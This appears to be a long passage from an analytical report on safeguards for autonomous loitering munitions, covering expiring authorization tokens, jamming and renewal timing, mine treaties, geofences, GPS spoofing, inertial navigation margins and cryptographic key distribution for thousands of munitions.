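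Designers could guard against careless tokens by building limits into the chip. It might reject any token that covers more than 25 square kilometres, lasts longer than an hour or allows people as targets. An officer in the field could not waive those limits, and the chip would have rejected a token for "everything" near Bakhmut. The ban on targeting people would still depend on the AI labelling them correctly. A government could also order chips without the limits, and other states would have trouble finding out, for much the same reason that Altmann thinks inspectors can't verify a weapon's software in advance.

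## Whether an authorization can stay current when the link is cut

An authorization that lasts only a few minutes lapses if the enemy jams the link, but a much longer one can remain valid after the commander cancels the attack. Suppose officers authorize a munition at minute 0 and the enemy jams its link at minute 5. The commander cancels the attack at minute 10, but the munition never receives the cancellation. If it holds a 30-minute token, it stays authorized for 20 more minutes. If it needs a renewal every two minutes, it disarms by minute 7, before the commander cancels the attack.

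But the munition would also disarm by minute 7 if the commander still wanted the attack. The table compares the two outcomes for a 30-minute mission, assuming each renewal lasts until the next one is due.

| Authorization | Disarms at | Time armed after the cancellation | Time lost if the commander never cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-minute token | Minute 30 | 20 minutes | None |
| Renewal every 15 minutes | Minute 15 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
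| Renewal every 10 minutes | Minute 10 | None | 20 minutes |
| Renewal every 2 minutes | Minute 7 at the latest | None | At least 23 minutes |

A cancelled attack can stay authorized for up to the full length of the window, and an enemy must jam the link for at most that long before the munition disarms. Shortening the window to protect civilians therefore also makes it easier for an enemy to disarm the munition by jamming.

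Ordinary radio losses are less of a problem, because headquarters can send renewals more often than it needs to. Suppose each renewal lasts two minutes and one message in ten is lost at random. If headquarters sends a renewal every two minutes, the authorization will lapse about twice in a 40-minute mission. If it sends one every 30 seconds, the authorization will lapse only after four losses in a row, which has less than a 1% chance of happening during the mission. Sending renewals more often doesn't help against steady jamming, which blocks all of them.

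Somebody also has to sign the renewals. Two officers who renew every two minutes for 40 minutes would have to sign about 40 times between them, and they would soon let a computer do it. An automatic renewal shows only that nobody has cancelled, but that is still useful. The officers could sign once for the area, the targets and an outer time limit, and headquarters could then send automatic two-minute renewals until an officer stopped them. The officers' judgment might be 40 minutes old by the end, but a decision to cancel would take effect within two minutes even if the link was down.

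### Mines that expire

Naval mines raised the same problem more than a century ago. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss. Because the hour starts when control ends rather than when the mine is laid, the rule works like an authorization that expires an hour after its last renewal.

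The convention has large gaps. States that didn't have suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The rules apply only if every state fighting the war is a party, and they have not strictly applied in any war since.

The rule that anchored mines must become harmless when they break loose has achieved little in the war in Ukraine. Tănase (2025), in *Operația multinațională de luptă contra minelor în Marea Neagră*, counts 131 incidents with drifting mines in the Black Sea between March 2022 and August 2025. Tănase, who commands the Romanian navy's diving centre, says the drifting mines were live, contrary to international law. Eighteen of the incidents were in the Romanian, Bulgarian and Turkish zones, and in one of them a mine exploded against the hull of a Romanian ship. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count, because nobody knows how many mines broke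 loose and became harmless. Tănase says whoever laid the mines knew they didn't meet the requirement, so the incidents are evidence about compliance more than about engineering.

The rules for landmines are more exact. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), published by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), allows no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it stop working, for example when a battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in no more than 1% of mines. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the treaty requires such features only "to the extent feasible".

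These timers start when the mine lands. Each is like a token that stays valid for a very long time, which an enemy can't jam and a commander can't cancel.

American self-destructing mines seem to have performed much worse in the 1991 Gulf War than the Pentagon's figures implied. The Pentagon put their failure rate at one in 10,000, and none of the almost 67,000 mines tested at a proving ground over 14 years had stayed live. At that rate, about 12 of the roughly 118,000 mines that US forces used in the war should have failed. But a contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977 failed mines there, according to a 2002 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. That is 1.7% of all the mines used, even if there were none in the other sectors.

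The Pentagon questioned the contractor's data, with some reason. The contractor reported finding 746 mines of one type, although US forces had reported firing only 432. In its reply to a draft of the report, the Pentagon also complained of factual inaccuracies and speculation. But even without the disputed type, there were 1,231 failed mines, about a hundred times the expected number. The Army's field manual said that 2 to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct, which is far more consistent with the contractor's count than with a failure rate of one in 10,000.

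Any of these rates would satisfy the treaty's 10% limit, which came five years after the war. The count doesn't show whether the mines met the 120-day limit, because a mine still on the ground may have a dead battery and no longer work.

The gap between results on the test range and in the desert suggests that locks, too, may be less reliable in the field than in tests. But an expiring authorization can fail more safely than a self-destructing mine. The mine must destroy itself to become safe, so a broken timer can leave it dangerous. A fail-closed lock leaves the munition disarmed if the timer breaks, unless the lock has stuck in the armed position.

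Disarming is also safer for bystanders than self-destruction. In March 2026, images appeared to show American anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz, Iran, and Iranian state television said several people had died. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that the mines' self-destruct setting could make them explode hours or days after landing, regardless of who was nearby.

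### Abort, fibre and homing

Some loitering munitions, such as the American Switchblade, already let an operator call off an attack in flight. If the abort message doesn't arrive, the attack goes ahead, so an enemy trying to protect its tanks gains nothing by jamming it. But if the munition must keep receiving renewals of its authorization, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming them.

US policy is closer to a system of renewals. Under Directive 3000.09, as Burak Oktenli summarizes it in an article for the Modern War Institute, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits on time, area and other conditions should end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. When the link is down, the weapon can't get that input, so the only option left is to end the attack.

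Armies have also tried to keep the link from failing. Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which makes the control link much harder to attack electronically. An operator can send an abort or a renewal through the fibre until the moment of impact, so even an authorization that lasts a few seconds would hinder such a drone very little. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and the cable can snag or break.

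Another method needs the link only until the last part of the flight. The operator picks a target on video, and software on the drone follows it even if jamming then cuts the picture. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a decision made at that distance is only 18 seconds old at impact. A lock could work well with this method if it started a 30-second authorization when the operator marked the target. However, the lock could not detect whether the software had lost the target and started following something else.

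### A test with traffic signals

How long a window should be depends on how quickly the facts behind the decision change. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem on the road, where an emergency vehicle asks a traffic signal for right of way and a roadside computer has to answer before the vehicle arrives. The test covered vehicle-to-roadside communications, not weapons.

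The roadside computer regularly checks that nobody has tampered with its own software. It should grant a request only under three conditions:

1. The latest check found no tampering.
2. The result of that check is recent enough.
3. The decision comes before the deadline, which is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed.

A driving simulator supplied the vehicle's distance and speed. The rest of the equipment was real, including a small computer of the kind the vehicle would carry, a roadside computer with a security chip, and the network between them. Nikou and colleagues timed 50 requests, and 95% took about 0.56 seconds or less. They used these times to calculate what would happen at 60 operating points, which combined four distances, three speeds and five moments in the checking cycle. A point passed if at least 95% of the measured times met all the conditions.

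| Time between checks | Points that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 54 |
| 1 second | 52 |
| 2 seconds | 46 |
| 5 seconds | 35 |
| 10 seconds | 24 |

The system's interval was normally two seconds and could be set as high as ten. Raising it from two seconds to ten lost 22 points, while making every decision five times slower lost 19. The interval is also much easier to change because it is only a setting, whereas decision speed depends on the hardware and the network.

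According to the results, the vehicle must send its request from a distance of at least its speed multiplied by the sum of the decision time and the age of the evidence. At 110 km/h, that is 17 metres with fresh evidence, 78 metres if the evidence is two seconds old, and 323 metres if it is ten seconds old.

Every failure in the study by Nikou and colleagues came from stale evidence, but this result partly reflects the study's design. They set the maximum age of the evidence equal to the deadline, so any late decision would also count as stale. They calculated the age of the evidence instead of measuring it, because the software recorded the time only to the nearest second. They did not test jamming. Decisions took 27% longer on average in seven trials on a congested network, but seven trials are too few to say how large the effect is.

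The same method can be used for munitions, although the counts don't carry over. Token 318, in the earlier example, covered a rectangle of 6 by 4 kilometres for 40 minutes. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels the length of that rectangle in six minutes, so after that every vehicle in the area could be one the officers never saw. If roads run through the area, even a few minutes is a fairly long window. Half an hour might be reasonable for warships in an empty stretch of sea.

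A lock could also record the reason for each refusal, as in the study. If most refusals come from expired authorizations, headquarters should send renewals more often or make each authorization last longer. If most come from decisions that arrive too late, headquarters needs a faster link or officers who decide more quickly.

### Getting a permission back

Jamming often comes and goes. The link may return for a few seconds, or the munition may get one clean position reading, so the lock needs a rule for whether to arm the munition again. In his August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes reducing permissions as soon as the evidence for them fails and restoring them slowly.

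If a munition regains permissions as easily as it loses them, it may keep switching between armed and disarmed when it is near the threshold. Thermostats avoid this problem by turning the heating on and off at different temperatures. For a weapon, Oktenli suggests that restoring permissions should require good evidence that lasts for some time, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination of these. He doesn't give a single figure because a short-range defence against a mass attack would need a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

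Suppose an enemy jams the munition's navigation for nine seconds out of every ten. If the permission returns with the first clean reading, the munition is armed for up to one second in ten, and the enemy chooses which second. If the lock requires 30 clean seconds in a row, the munition stays disarmed throughout.

However, slow recovery also makes the enemy's work easier, because jamming for one second in every 30 could keep the munition disarmed. Oktenli argues for slow recovery on the grounds that intermittent jamming can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, but this is also a reason not to make recovery very slow. Designers can reduce the problem by tolerating short gaps. For example, a one-second break in the radio link won't disarm a munition whose last renewal is good for two minutes.

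Oktenli also wants each permission to depend on the evidence used to grant it. If the sensor picture, software version, position or tracked target changes before the attack, the permission should no longer be valid. The token design described earlier breaks this rule because its chip can close the interlock again as soon as a munition drifts back into the authorized area. Under Oktenli's rule, the munition would first have to hold a steady position inside the area for some time or receive a new token.

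Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a similar rule for software. Each change in what an agent may do advances a version number, and every approved action carries the number under which it was approved. Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. If new evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, the version becomes 42, and the system refuses the old order at the last step. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, and the system rejected outdated actions. Unlike a trading agent, however, a jammed munition can't ask for approval again, so it must regain permission using its own sensors or stay disarmed.

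Oktenli reports no trials of his rule, but he does describe how to run them. He proposes that testers jam and deceive the weapon while plotting what it has permission to do at each moment, and look for permissions that return too early or remain after a change of software. That would be a much better test of a lock than checking whether it accepts valid tokens and rejects forged ones.

### Jamming as a safe zone

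If jamming disarms munitions, an enemy can protect an area from them by jamming it continuously. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that the enemy is already attacking communications, navigation and sensors. Leaving a weapon with full authority, he argues, "simply converts uncertainty into permission" and does nothing to defeat those attacks.

He also proposes that planners decide before the mission what a weapon may do when jammed. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agree, but need outside confirmation for others.

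The first part of this reply is true but doesn't remove the safe zone, because a munition that can follow a tank but not attack it leaves the crew safe. It would be better to let the weapon keep attacking certain targets. The jammer is a natural candidate because it gives away its position whenever it transmits, and a military jammer is a military objective by nature. A token could therefore have a long window for jammers and a short one for vehicles, if the munition's sensors could tell a jammer from a mobile phone mast.

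The size of the safe zone also depends on how long each authorization lasts. A munition flying at 100 km/h that receives a renewal at the edge of the jammed area can travel about 3.3 kilometres before a two-minute authorization expires. It can travel nearly 17 kilometres on a ten-minute authorization and 50 on a 30-minute one.

Planners could base the authorization window on travel time, much as Nikou and colleagues derived their deadline from distance and speed. If the jamming extends 10 kilometres in every direction, the munition needs six minutes to reach the centre. An eight-minute token issued at the edge would leave two minutes to find the target. A cancellation might then fail to reach the munition for up to eight minutes, which is a real drawback but far better than leaving the munition armed for the whole flight.

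This works only if the officers know roughly how far the jamming extends and can still reach the munition at the edge. It works badly where civilians move through the area, since eight minutes is long enough for a bus to arrive. In such places an army may have to accept the safe zone or use a weapon that someone can control to the end.

### Clocks and one-way broadcasts

A token's time window is reliable only if the munition's clock is correct. If an enemy could set the clock back by 30 minutes, the token would last 30 minutes longer than the officers intended, and setting the clock forward could open a future window early. Satellite navigation signals carry the time, but an enemy can fake them.

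The munition needs very little outside help. Technicians can set its clock through the launcher's cable, and a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million will be off by about 0.05 seconds after 40 minutes. The security chip can therefore ignore outside time signals after launch. The chip should also have its own power supply.

A munition can check that an authorization is recent without relying on a shared clock. It sends headquarters a random number that it has never used before, and headquarters signs that number along with its approval. An old recording can't contain the new number, so headquarters must have signed the approval after the munition sent the number. But this requires a two-way link, and a munition that transmits may give away its position.

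A one-way broadcast avoids both problems. Headquarters repeats signed renewals and cancellations, and the munitions only receive. The same message can reach all 24. Like a token, each message needs a time or serial number to prevent replays.

Renewals can also get through jamming that would ruin a video link. Suppose headquarters sends a 1,000-bit renewal over 30 seconds, or about 33 bits per second. A video link might carry two million bits per second. With the same transmitter power, each bit of the renewal gets about 60,000 times as much energy, so a jammer has to be much stronger or much closer to drown it out. However, the munition has to wait 30 seconds for the whole message.

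The drawback is that headquarters never learns which munitions have received a message. Suppose jamming leaves each message only a 20% chance of reaching a given munition. If headquarters repeats a cancellation ten times, about 89% of the munitions will receive it, and on average two or three of the 24 will not. Those will still disarm once the renewals stop, at most two minutes after the last renewal they received. But jamming also blocks renewals. If headquarters sends a two-minute renewal every 30 seconds, a munition that receives one message in five will be locked about 41% of the time, even if nobody has cancelled the authorization.

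## Whether a munition can be confined to an area

A munition that has lost its link can't receive an order from the officers cancelling an attack, but it can still check whether it is inside the area they approved. This check, called a geofence, consists of a stored boundary, an estimate of the munition's position, and a rule for what happens at the edge.

The boundary is usually a list of corners. To test a position, the security chip runs an imaginary line outwards from it and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. The position is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The same test works if the officers cut a town out of the area by drawing a second boundary around it. The chip has to repeat the test often, because a munition flying at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second.

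The test is simple and hard to get wrong. Most of the trouble comes from the position estimate and the rule at the edge.

### Limiting flight and limiting arming

A flight fence acts on the autopilot, making the munition turn back, land or stop its engine at the boundary, but the warhead may still be live. An arming fence acts on the interlock and prevents the warhead from detonating outside the area, though the munition can still go there.

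The arming fence is more dependable than the flight fence because it can run on the separate security chip. The flight fence depends on the flight computer, so a fault there can send the munition over the boundary. A designer could use both, with the flight fence set inside the arming fence to leave room for a turn. At 100 km/h and a 30-degree bank, the turning radius is about 136 metres.

Romania has asked Ukraine for a harsher rule on what a munition does at the edge of its permitted area. *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Marica, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost contact with four sea drones near Sevastopol, about 250 km from the Romanian coast, on 4 June 2026 and suspected Russian electronic warfare. One of them exploded the next day in the port of Constanța, injuring nobody. It had covered the distance in no more than a day and a half, averaging at least 7 km/h,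 which suggests that its engine was still running. If so, a geofence that cut the engine might have kept it out at sea.

Romania's acting defence minister, Radu Miruță, wants any Ukrainian-made drone launched into the Black Sea to self-destruct if it strays into Romanian waters. RBC-Ukraine reports that an onboard processor would trigger the explosion even without a link. *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that the foreign minister spoke of drones exploding before they reach those waters, while BlackSeaNews described this as one possibility under discussion.

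Self-destruction would protect a port from a live drone boat, but a boat that had miscalculated its position might explode beside a merchant ship. An arming fence avoids that danger but leaves a disarmed boat full of explosives for somebody to collect.

### Twelve years of civilian fences

Consumer drones have had flight fences for much longer. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, introduced its system in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone used GPS to compare its location with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app, and would not fly into restricted airspace. A 2015 update let users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some of the zones themselves.

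Some owners altered the software to remove the limits, and others paid for modifications that did the same. Soldiers in the war in Ukraine have also flown DJI drones with altered software.

DJI eventually dropped its hard limits. From 13 January 2025, its US apps replaced DJI's zone data with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", as DJI (2025) announced. Pilots now get an alert and can fly on. DJI had begun the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier. In November 2025 it extended the change to its remaining markets and said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026.

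DJI gave its reasons in a second post, which came three days after the first according to AOPA, an American pilots' association:

- Regulators hold the operator responsible, and in more than a decade they had not made geofencing mandatory.
- A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system and still have to wait while DJI manually reviewed a request to unlock the drone. This delayed public safety agencies on lifesaving work.
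- DJI had based its zones around airports on an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps.

DJI denied any political motive and said the system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That description is hard to reconcile with a system that stopped drones from entering restricted airspace. The company also said the change in Europe had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no figures.

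Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) recounts that, shortly before DJI removed its flight limits in the US, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The limits were still in place, so their removal can't have caused the collision. If anything, the case shows that such limits don't keep every drone out of a restricted area.

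Only some of this applies to munitions. A soldier who edits the boundary in a token makes its signature invalid, though someone who captured the munition and worked on it in a workshop might bypass the check altogether. The area is also specific to one attack, whereas DJI had to keep a map of the whole world up to date. But armies would face similar delays. A unit whose target had moved 300 metres outside the approved area would have to wait for a new token, much as a rescue team had to wait for DJI.

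### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long the signal from each satellite took to arrive and converts the times into distances. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so small timing errors produce large position errors. Spoofing replaces real signals with false ones. Thomas Withington, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*, says much of it consists of sending a fake signal with incorrect timing information.

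If jamming leaves the receiver without a position, a fail-closed geofence lock disarms the munition. Spoofing makes the receiver report a false position, and the munition may stay armed if that position is inside the permitted area.

Ukraine has used spoofing on a large scale against Russia's Shahed attack drones. Russia launched 188 on 26 November 2024. Ukrainian forces shot down 76 and diverted 95, about half, by manipulating the satellite coordinates that guided them, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. The outlet also reports that 43 drones ended up in Belarus between 24 and 26 November. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Euronews (2024) that the drones have protection against jamming but that the false signals were "kind of sneaking in".

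These figures probably overstate the effect of spoofing. They come from Ukraine's air force, and the counts of "lost" drones include decoys, some of which may have run out of fuel. But the drones that crossed into Belarus, Russia's ally, are good evidence that many went badly off course, because Russia had no reason to send them there.

Russia also appears to use electronic warfare to divert Ukrainian drones. On 7 May 2026 two of them flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and hit an oil depot 40 km from the border, damaging four empty tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. Sybiha had an interest in blaming Russia,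 but drones had already hit all three Baltic states in March, and Ukraine had no motive to attack any of them.

The incursions continued on 1 September, when one drone entered Estonia and another headed for the border city of Narva before turning back, according to *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026). At least four more strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on the night before 11 November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

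Interference also affects people outside the war. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* describes ships in the Baltic Sea calculating wrong coordinates and drifting off course. In September 2025, someone tried to jam the GPS signal of an aircraft carrying Spain's defence minister to Lithuania.

An arming fence that excluded Latvia might not have disarmed the drones that hit the Latvian depot. If spoofing had caused their receivers to calculate that they were still over Russia, a fence that relied on those receivers would have left the warheads armed over the territory it was meant to protect.

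### What an authenticated signal proves

One remedy is to make satellite signals harder to fake. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a free authentication service called OSNMA since 2025. It works in four steps:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data, which describe its orbit and clock, with a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key.
2. About 30 seconds later, the system broadcasts the key.
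3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain of keys that Galileo's operators have vouched for with a digital signature.
4. The receiver uses the key to check the tag.

A forger would need the key before it became public. The receiver must know the time to within some tens of seconds, or it might accept data forged after the key's release. A chip whose clock is off by 0.05 seconds after 40 minutes easily meets this requirement.

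A valid tag proves that the data came from Galileo unaltered, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite. This matters because the receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times. An enemy can pick up genuine signals with an antenna and rebroadcast them. A receiver that locks on to the rebroadcast will calculate the position of the enemy's antenna instead of its own, even though every tag is valid.

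If the antenna is 10 km away, the rebroadcast arrives about 33 microseconds late. A very good clock would reveal this delay, but the chip's clock is more than a thousand times too coarse to detect it.

M-code, the newer military GPS signal, offers more protection because it encrypts the part of the signal that receivers use for timing, so an enemy without the key can't generate a convincing copy. The enemy could still in principle rebroadcast the real signal, and a strong enough jammer can still drown it out. Every M-code receiver also needs secret keys, which adds to the work of supplying keys to thousands of munitions.

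Both systems rule out the easiest forgeries, but neither proves that a munition is at the position its receiver calculates. A failed check is a clear reason for the chip to disarm the munition.

### Navigating without satellites

A munition can also estimate its position with inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known point, the navigation computer adds up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get distance. Nobody can jam or spoof this by radio, but small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of roughly ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the munition will be about 250 metres off after 12 minutes.

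A munition can correct this drift by matching camera images against stored pictures of the ground. Each match gives a new position and resets the error. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has fitted such a system to some of its Geran drones, its version of the Shahed. The method works poorly over open water, in fog, or where shelling has changed the landscape.

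Image matching also needs a powerful computer, probably the one that runs the target-recognition AI, and the security chip shouldn't rely on that computer for its position. Inertial navigation is simple enough to run on the chip itself.

A sensible design would check satellite positions against the chip's own inertial estimate. If that estimate were accurate to 200 metres, the chip could reject any satellite position more than 200 metres away from it. A false position several kilometres off would fail at once. An enemy who shifted the satellite position slowly might stay within the tolerance, but the total error would be at most 400 metres, with the inertial estimate 200 metres off and the false position another 200 metres off in the same direction. The chip must not use satellite positions to correct its inertial estimate during the flight, because an enemy could then slowly shift both.

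This check might have kept the warheads disarmed over Latvia. If a drone had flown 900 km with an inertial error of 1% of the distance, its position estimate would have been off by up to 9 km, which is much less than the 40 km between the border and the depot. However, a slow drone takes several hours to fly that far, and cheap sensors would drift much more than 1% without a camera to correct the estimate.

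### Drawing the fence inside the real limit

The boundary in the token has to allow for these errors. Suppose a munition navigates without satellites and its position error is at most 1% of the distance it has flown. After 20 km, the error can be 200 metres. A munition that calculates its position as just inside the fence may be up to 200 metres beyond it, so the officers must draw the fence at least 200 metres inside the real limit.

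The margin takes up more of the area as the distance grows. The table uses the 6 by 4 kilometre rectangle from the earlier example, token 318.

| Distance flown without a correction | Margin on each side | Area left for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 200 m | 20.2 km² (84%) |
| 50 km | 500 m | 15 km² (63%) |
| 100 km | 1 km | 8 km² (33%) |
| 200 km | 2 km | None |

These figures treat 1% as the largest possible error. Manufacturers often quote a typical error instead, which makes the margin too small. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 metres, a munition whose estimated position is exactly on the fence has a 16% chance of being more than 200 metres outside it. A margin of 400 metres reduces the chance to about 2%, and 600 metres to about 0.1%.

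If the limit runs along the first row of houses in a town, the margin prevents the munition from attacking anything in the 200 metres before them, and an enemy who works this out will park tanks there. The margin also accounts only for the munition's position, not for fragments from its warhead. If those can injure people 100 metres away, the margin has to be 300 metres.

A town in the middle of the area is worse. If the town is round and one kilometre across, a 200-metre margin makes the excluded circle 1.4 kilometres across, about twice the town's area. Widening the margin to one kilometre makes the circle three kilometres across, nine times the town's area.

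If a person subtracts the margin for navigation error by hand, a commander will be tempted to draw the fence at the real limit and hope the error is small, and the lock can't prevent this. It would be better for the officers to sign the real limit and for the chip to subtract the margin, using the distance flown since the last reliable position.

### Disarming or continuing when the position is in doubt

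An automatic margin also handles jamming better than disarming immediately. When the satellite signal disappears, the chip can start from its last reliable position and widen the margin as the munition flies on. The munition stays armed as long as every place it could be is inside the area. With an error of 1% of the distance flown, a munition 500 metres inside the limit could fly another 50 km before the lock disarmed it, which takes half an hour at 100 km/h. A munition 100 metres inside would have six minutes.

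This is a reasonable compromise, provided the last position was reliable. An enemy could spoof the signal and then jam it, so the chip should accept only positions that agreed with its inertial estimate.

Once the margin for position error is as large as the permitted area, the lock has to either disarm the munition or let it continue. If it disarms the munition, the jamming has succeeded. If it lets the munition continue, the munition may detonate outside the limit, and how bad that is depends on what is there. Continuing might be justified against a warship with twenty kilometres of empty sea around it, but the munition should disarm near a town or an allied border.

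Latvia's experience suggests that armies could easily underestimate the consequences of letting a munition continue. The strike on the depot injured nobody, yet schools closed, NATO scrambled fighters, and the Latvian defence minister lost his job. Ukraine had no targets in Latvia, so a fence along the border would have kept it only from striking the strip of Russia within the margin.

The trend in navigation is making it easier to confine a munition to an area. In December 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov, the adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that electronic defences over Kyiv block Shaheds guided by satellite or radio but that autonomous ones still hit the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. A drone that can reach Kyiv without satellites could also stay within a boundary without them, though it may have no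 link through which anyone could cancel the attack.

Even a perfect fence would not affect what the munition attacks inside the boundary. In the earlier example, the software flagged an average of 1.2 of the 60 civilian vehicles in the area as tanks. The flagged vehicles were inside the fence, so the lock would have allowed the munition to attack them.

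## Whether codes can be delivered to thousands of small munitions

A munition can't check an authorization unless it already contains the right key. Nuclear custodians could enter codes one weapon at a time, under guard, at a known place. An army that wants to lock 10,000 loitering munitions has to get keys into all of them, often while they are in crates near the front, and be able to change those keys after a theft.

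### Shared secrets, separate secrets and public keys

The simplest scheme puts the same secret key in every munition. Any headquarters with the key can authorize any munition, but so can an enemy who extracts the key from a single captured munition.

Giving each unit its own secret key limits the damage from a theft. If 20 units have 500 munitions each, one stolen key exposes 500 munitions rather than all 10,000. The drawback is that a unit that runs short can't fire its neighbour's munitions until someone loads them with a new key or shares the existing one. The nuclear locks that opened a whole group of weapons with one code involved the same trade-off.

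If each munition has its own secret, the secret from a captured one won't work on the others. But headquarters then has to keep a list of 10,000 secrets and serial numbers, and anyone who steals the list can arm every munition on it.

Public-key signatures remove the need for a list of codes. Every munition contains the same public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, and only commanders hold the secret keys.

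| Scheme | What technicians load | What a key from one munition exposes | What a theft at headquarters exposes | How to revoke a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared secret | The same secret in all 10,000 | All 10,000 | All 10,000 | Reload all 10,000 |
| One secret per unit | The unit's secret in its 500 | 500 | Every unit whose secret is there | Reload the unit's 500 |
| One secret per munition | A different secret in each | One | Every munition on the list | Reload or discard that munition; reload all if the list leaks |
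| Public key | The same public key in all 10,000 | None | Whatever the stolen signing keys can approve | Stop the munitions from accepting the stolen signing key |

The public-key scheme is clearly the best of the four against capture. Its weakness is that it depends on individual commanders, who may be killed, captured or promoted. If each munition stored its own officers' public keys, as in the token example, technicians would have to update it whenever one of those officers was replaced.

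With certificates, a munition can accept approvals from a new officer without having that officer's key loaded in advance. At the factory, technicians load a single "root" public key into each munition, and headquarters keeps the matching secret key in a vault. Headquarters uses the secret key to sign certificates, short messages stating that a named officer may approve attacks with a particular public key until a particular date. Each token arrives with its signers' certificates. The munition checks the certificates with the root key, then checks the token with the officers' public keys.

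Revocation is harder, because a munition in a crate can't be told that headquarters has cancelled a certificate. Headquarters can issue certificates that expire quickly, so that a stolen key stops working after, say, seven days at most, and the launcher can give the munition a signed list of cancelled certificates just before launch. But with certificates that short, a headquarters that loses contact for a week can no longer authorize anything.

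If someone steals the root secret key, every munition needs a new root public key. The factory could load a second root public key as a spare, with its secret key kept in a different vault. Headquarters could then use the spare to replace the first.

### The labour of loading

If loading takes one minute per munition, 10,000 munitions take about 167 person-hours, or almost 17 hours for each of ten technicians. An army that changed these munitions' shared key every month would spend 2,000 hours a year on it, roughly one full-time job. A single reload of the million or more drones that Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded would take nearly 17,000 hours.

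The one-minute figure is an assumption, and real loading equipment varies a great deal. *Crypto Key Entry Using AN/CYZ-10 (Special ANCD)*, a page from a US Army manual, lists eleven steps for loading one GPS key into an older receiver. Airforce Technology describes a newer hand-held loader that transfers keys at the press of a button and holds up to 40 of them. That is plenty if the munitions share a key, but if each has its own secret, someone would have to refill the loader 250 times.

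Public keys remove most of this work because keys do not have to be reloaded when the commander changes, only when the root key changes, which should be rare.

Encrypted loading reduces the rest. Weinstein and colleagues, whose patented module for small guided weapons uses a new key for each mission, describe the process:

1. The factory gives each munition its own pair of keys. The secret key stays inside, and a label or radio tag carries the public key or an identifier for looking it up.
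2. The munition goes into storage without any mission key, so a thief who takes it from the warehouse finds no key that can control it.
3. Before launch, the control unit scans the tag and generates a new mission key.
4. The control unit encrypts the mission key so that only this munition can read it, signs the result and loads it.
5. The munition checks the signature with a root public key from the factory and decrypts the mission key.

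Because the mission key is encrypted, it could also be sent over an ordinary network or carried by someone without a security clearance. One connector could serve a whole launch box. If each box holds 24 munitions and takes a minute to load, 10,000 munitions take about seven hours, instead of 167 if each munition were loaded separately. But the munitions need power and a connection during loading, so nobody can rekey a sealed crate in a bunker by radio unless its electronics are running.

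The U.S. Air Force and Army have been working for years to replace manual delivery of cryptographic keys. The Air Force's *Information Systems Security Program* (2019) describes a "man-out-of-the-loop" system that would carry keys electronically from the computer that generates them to the device that uses them. (The phrase refers to couriers, not to decisions about attacks.) The system is meant to stop people from leaking or delaying keys while they transport or load them. Hand loading will not disappear soon, however. According to Defense Advancement's *Next Generation Cryptographic Key Loader for US Army*, the Army plans to buy 265,000 new hand-held loaders over ten years.

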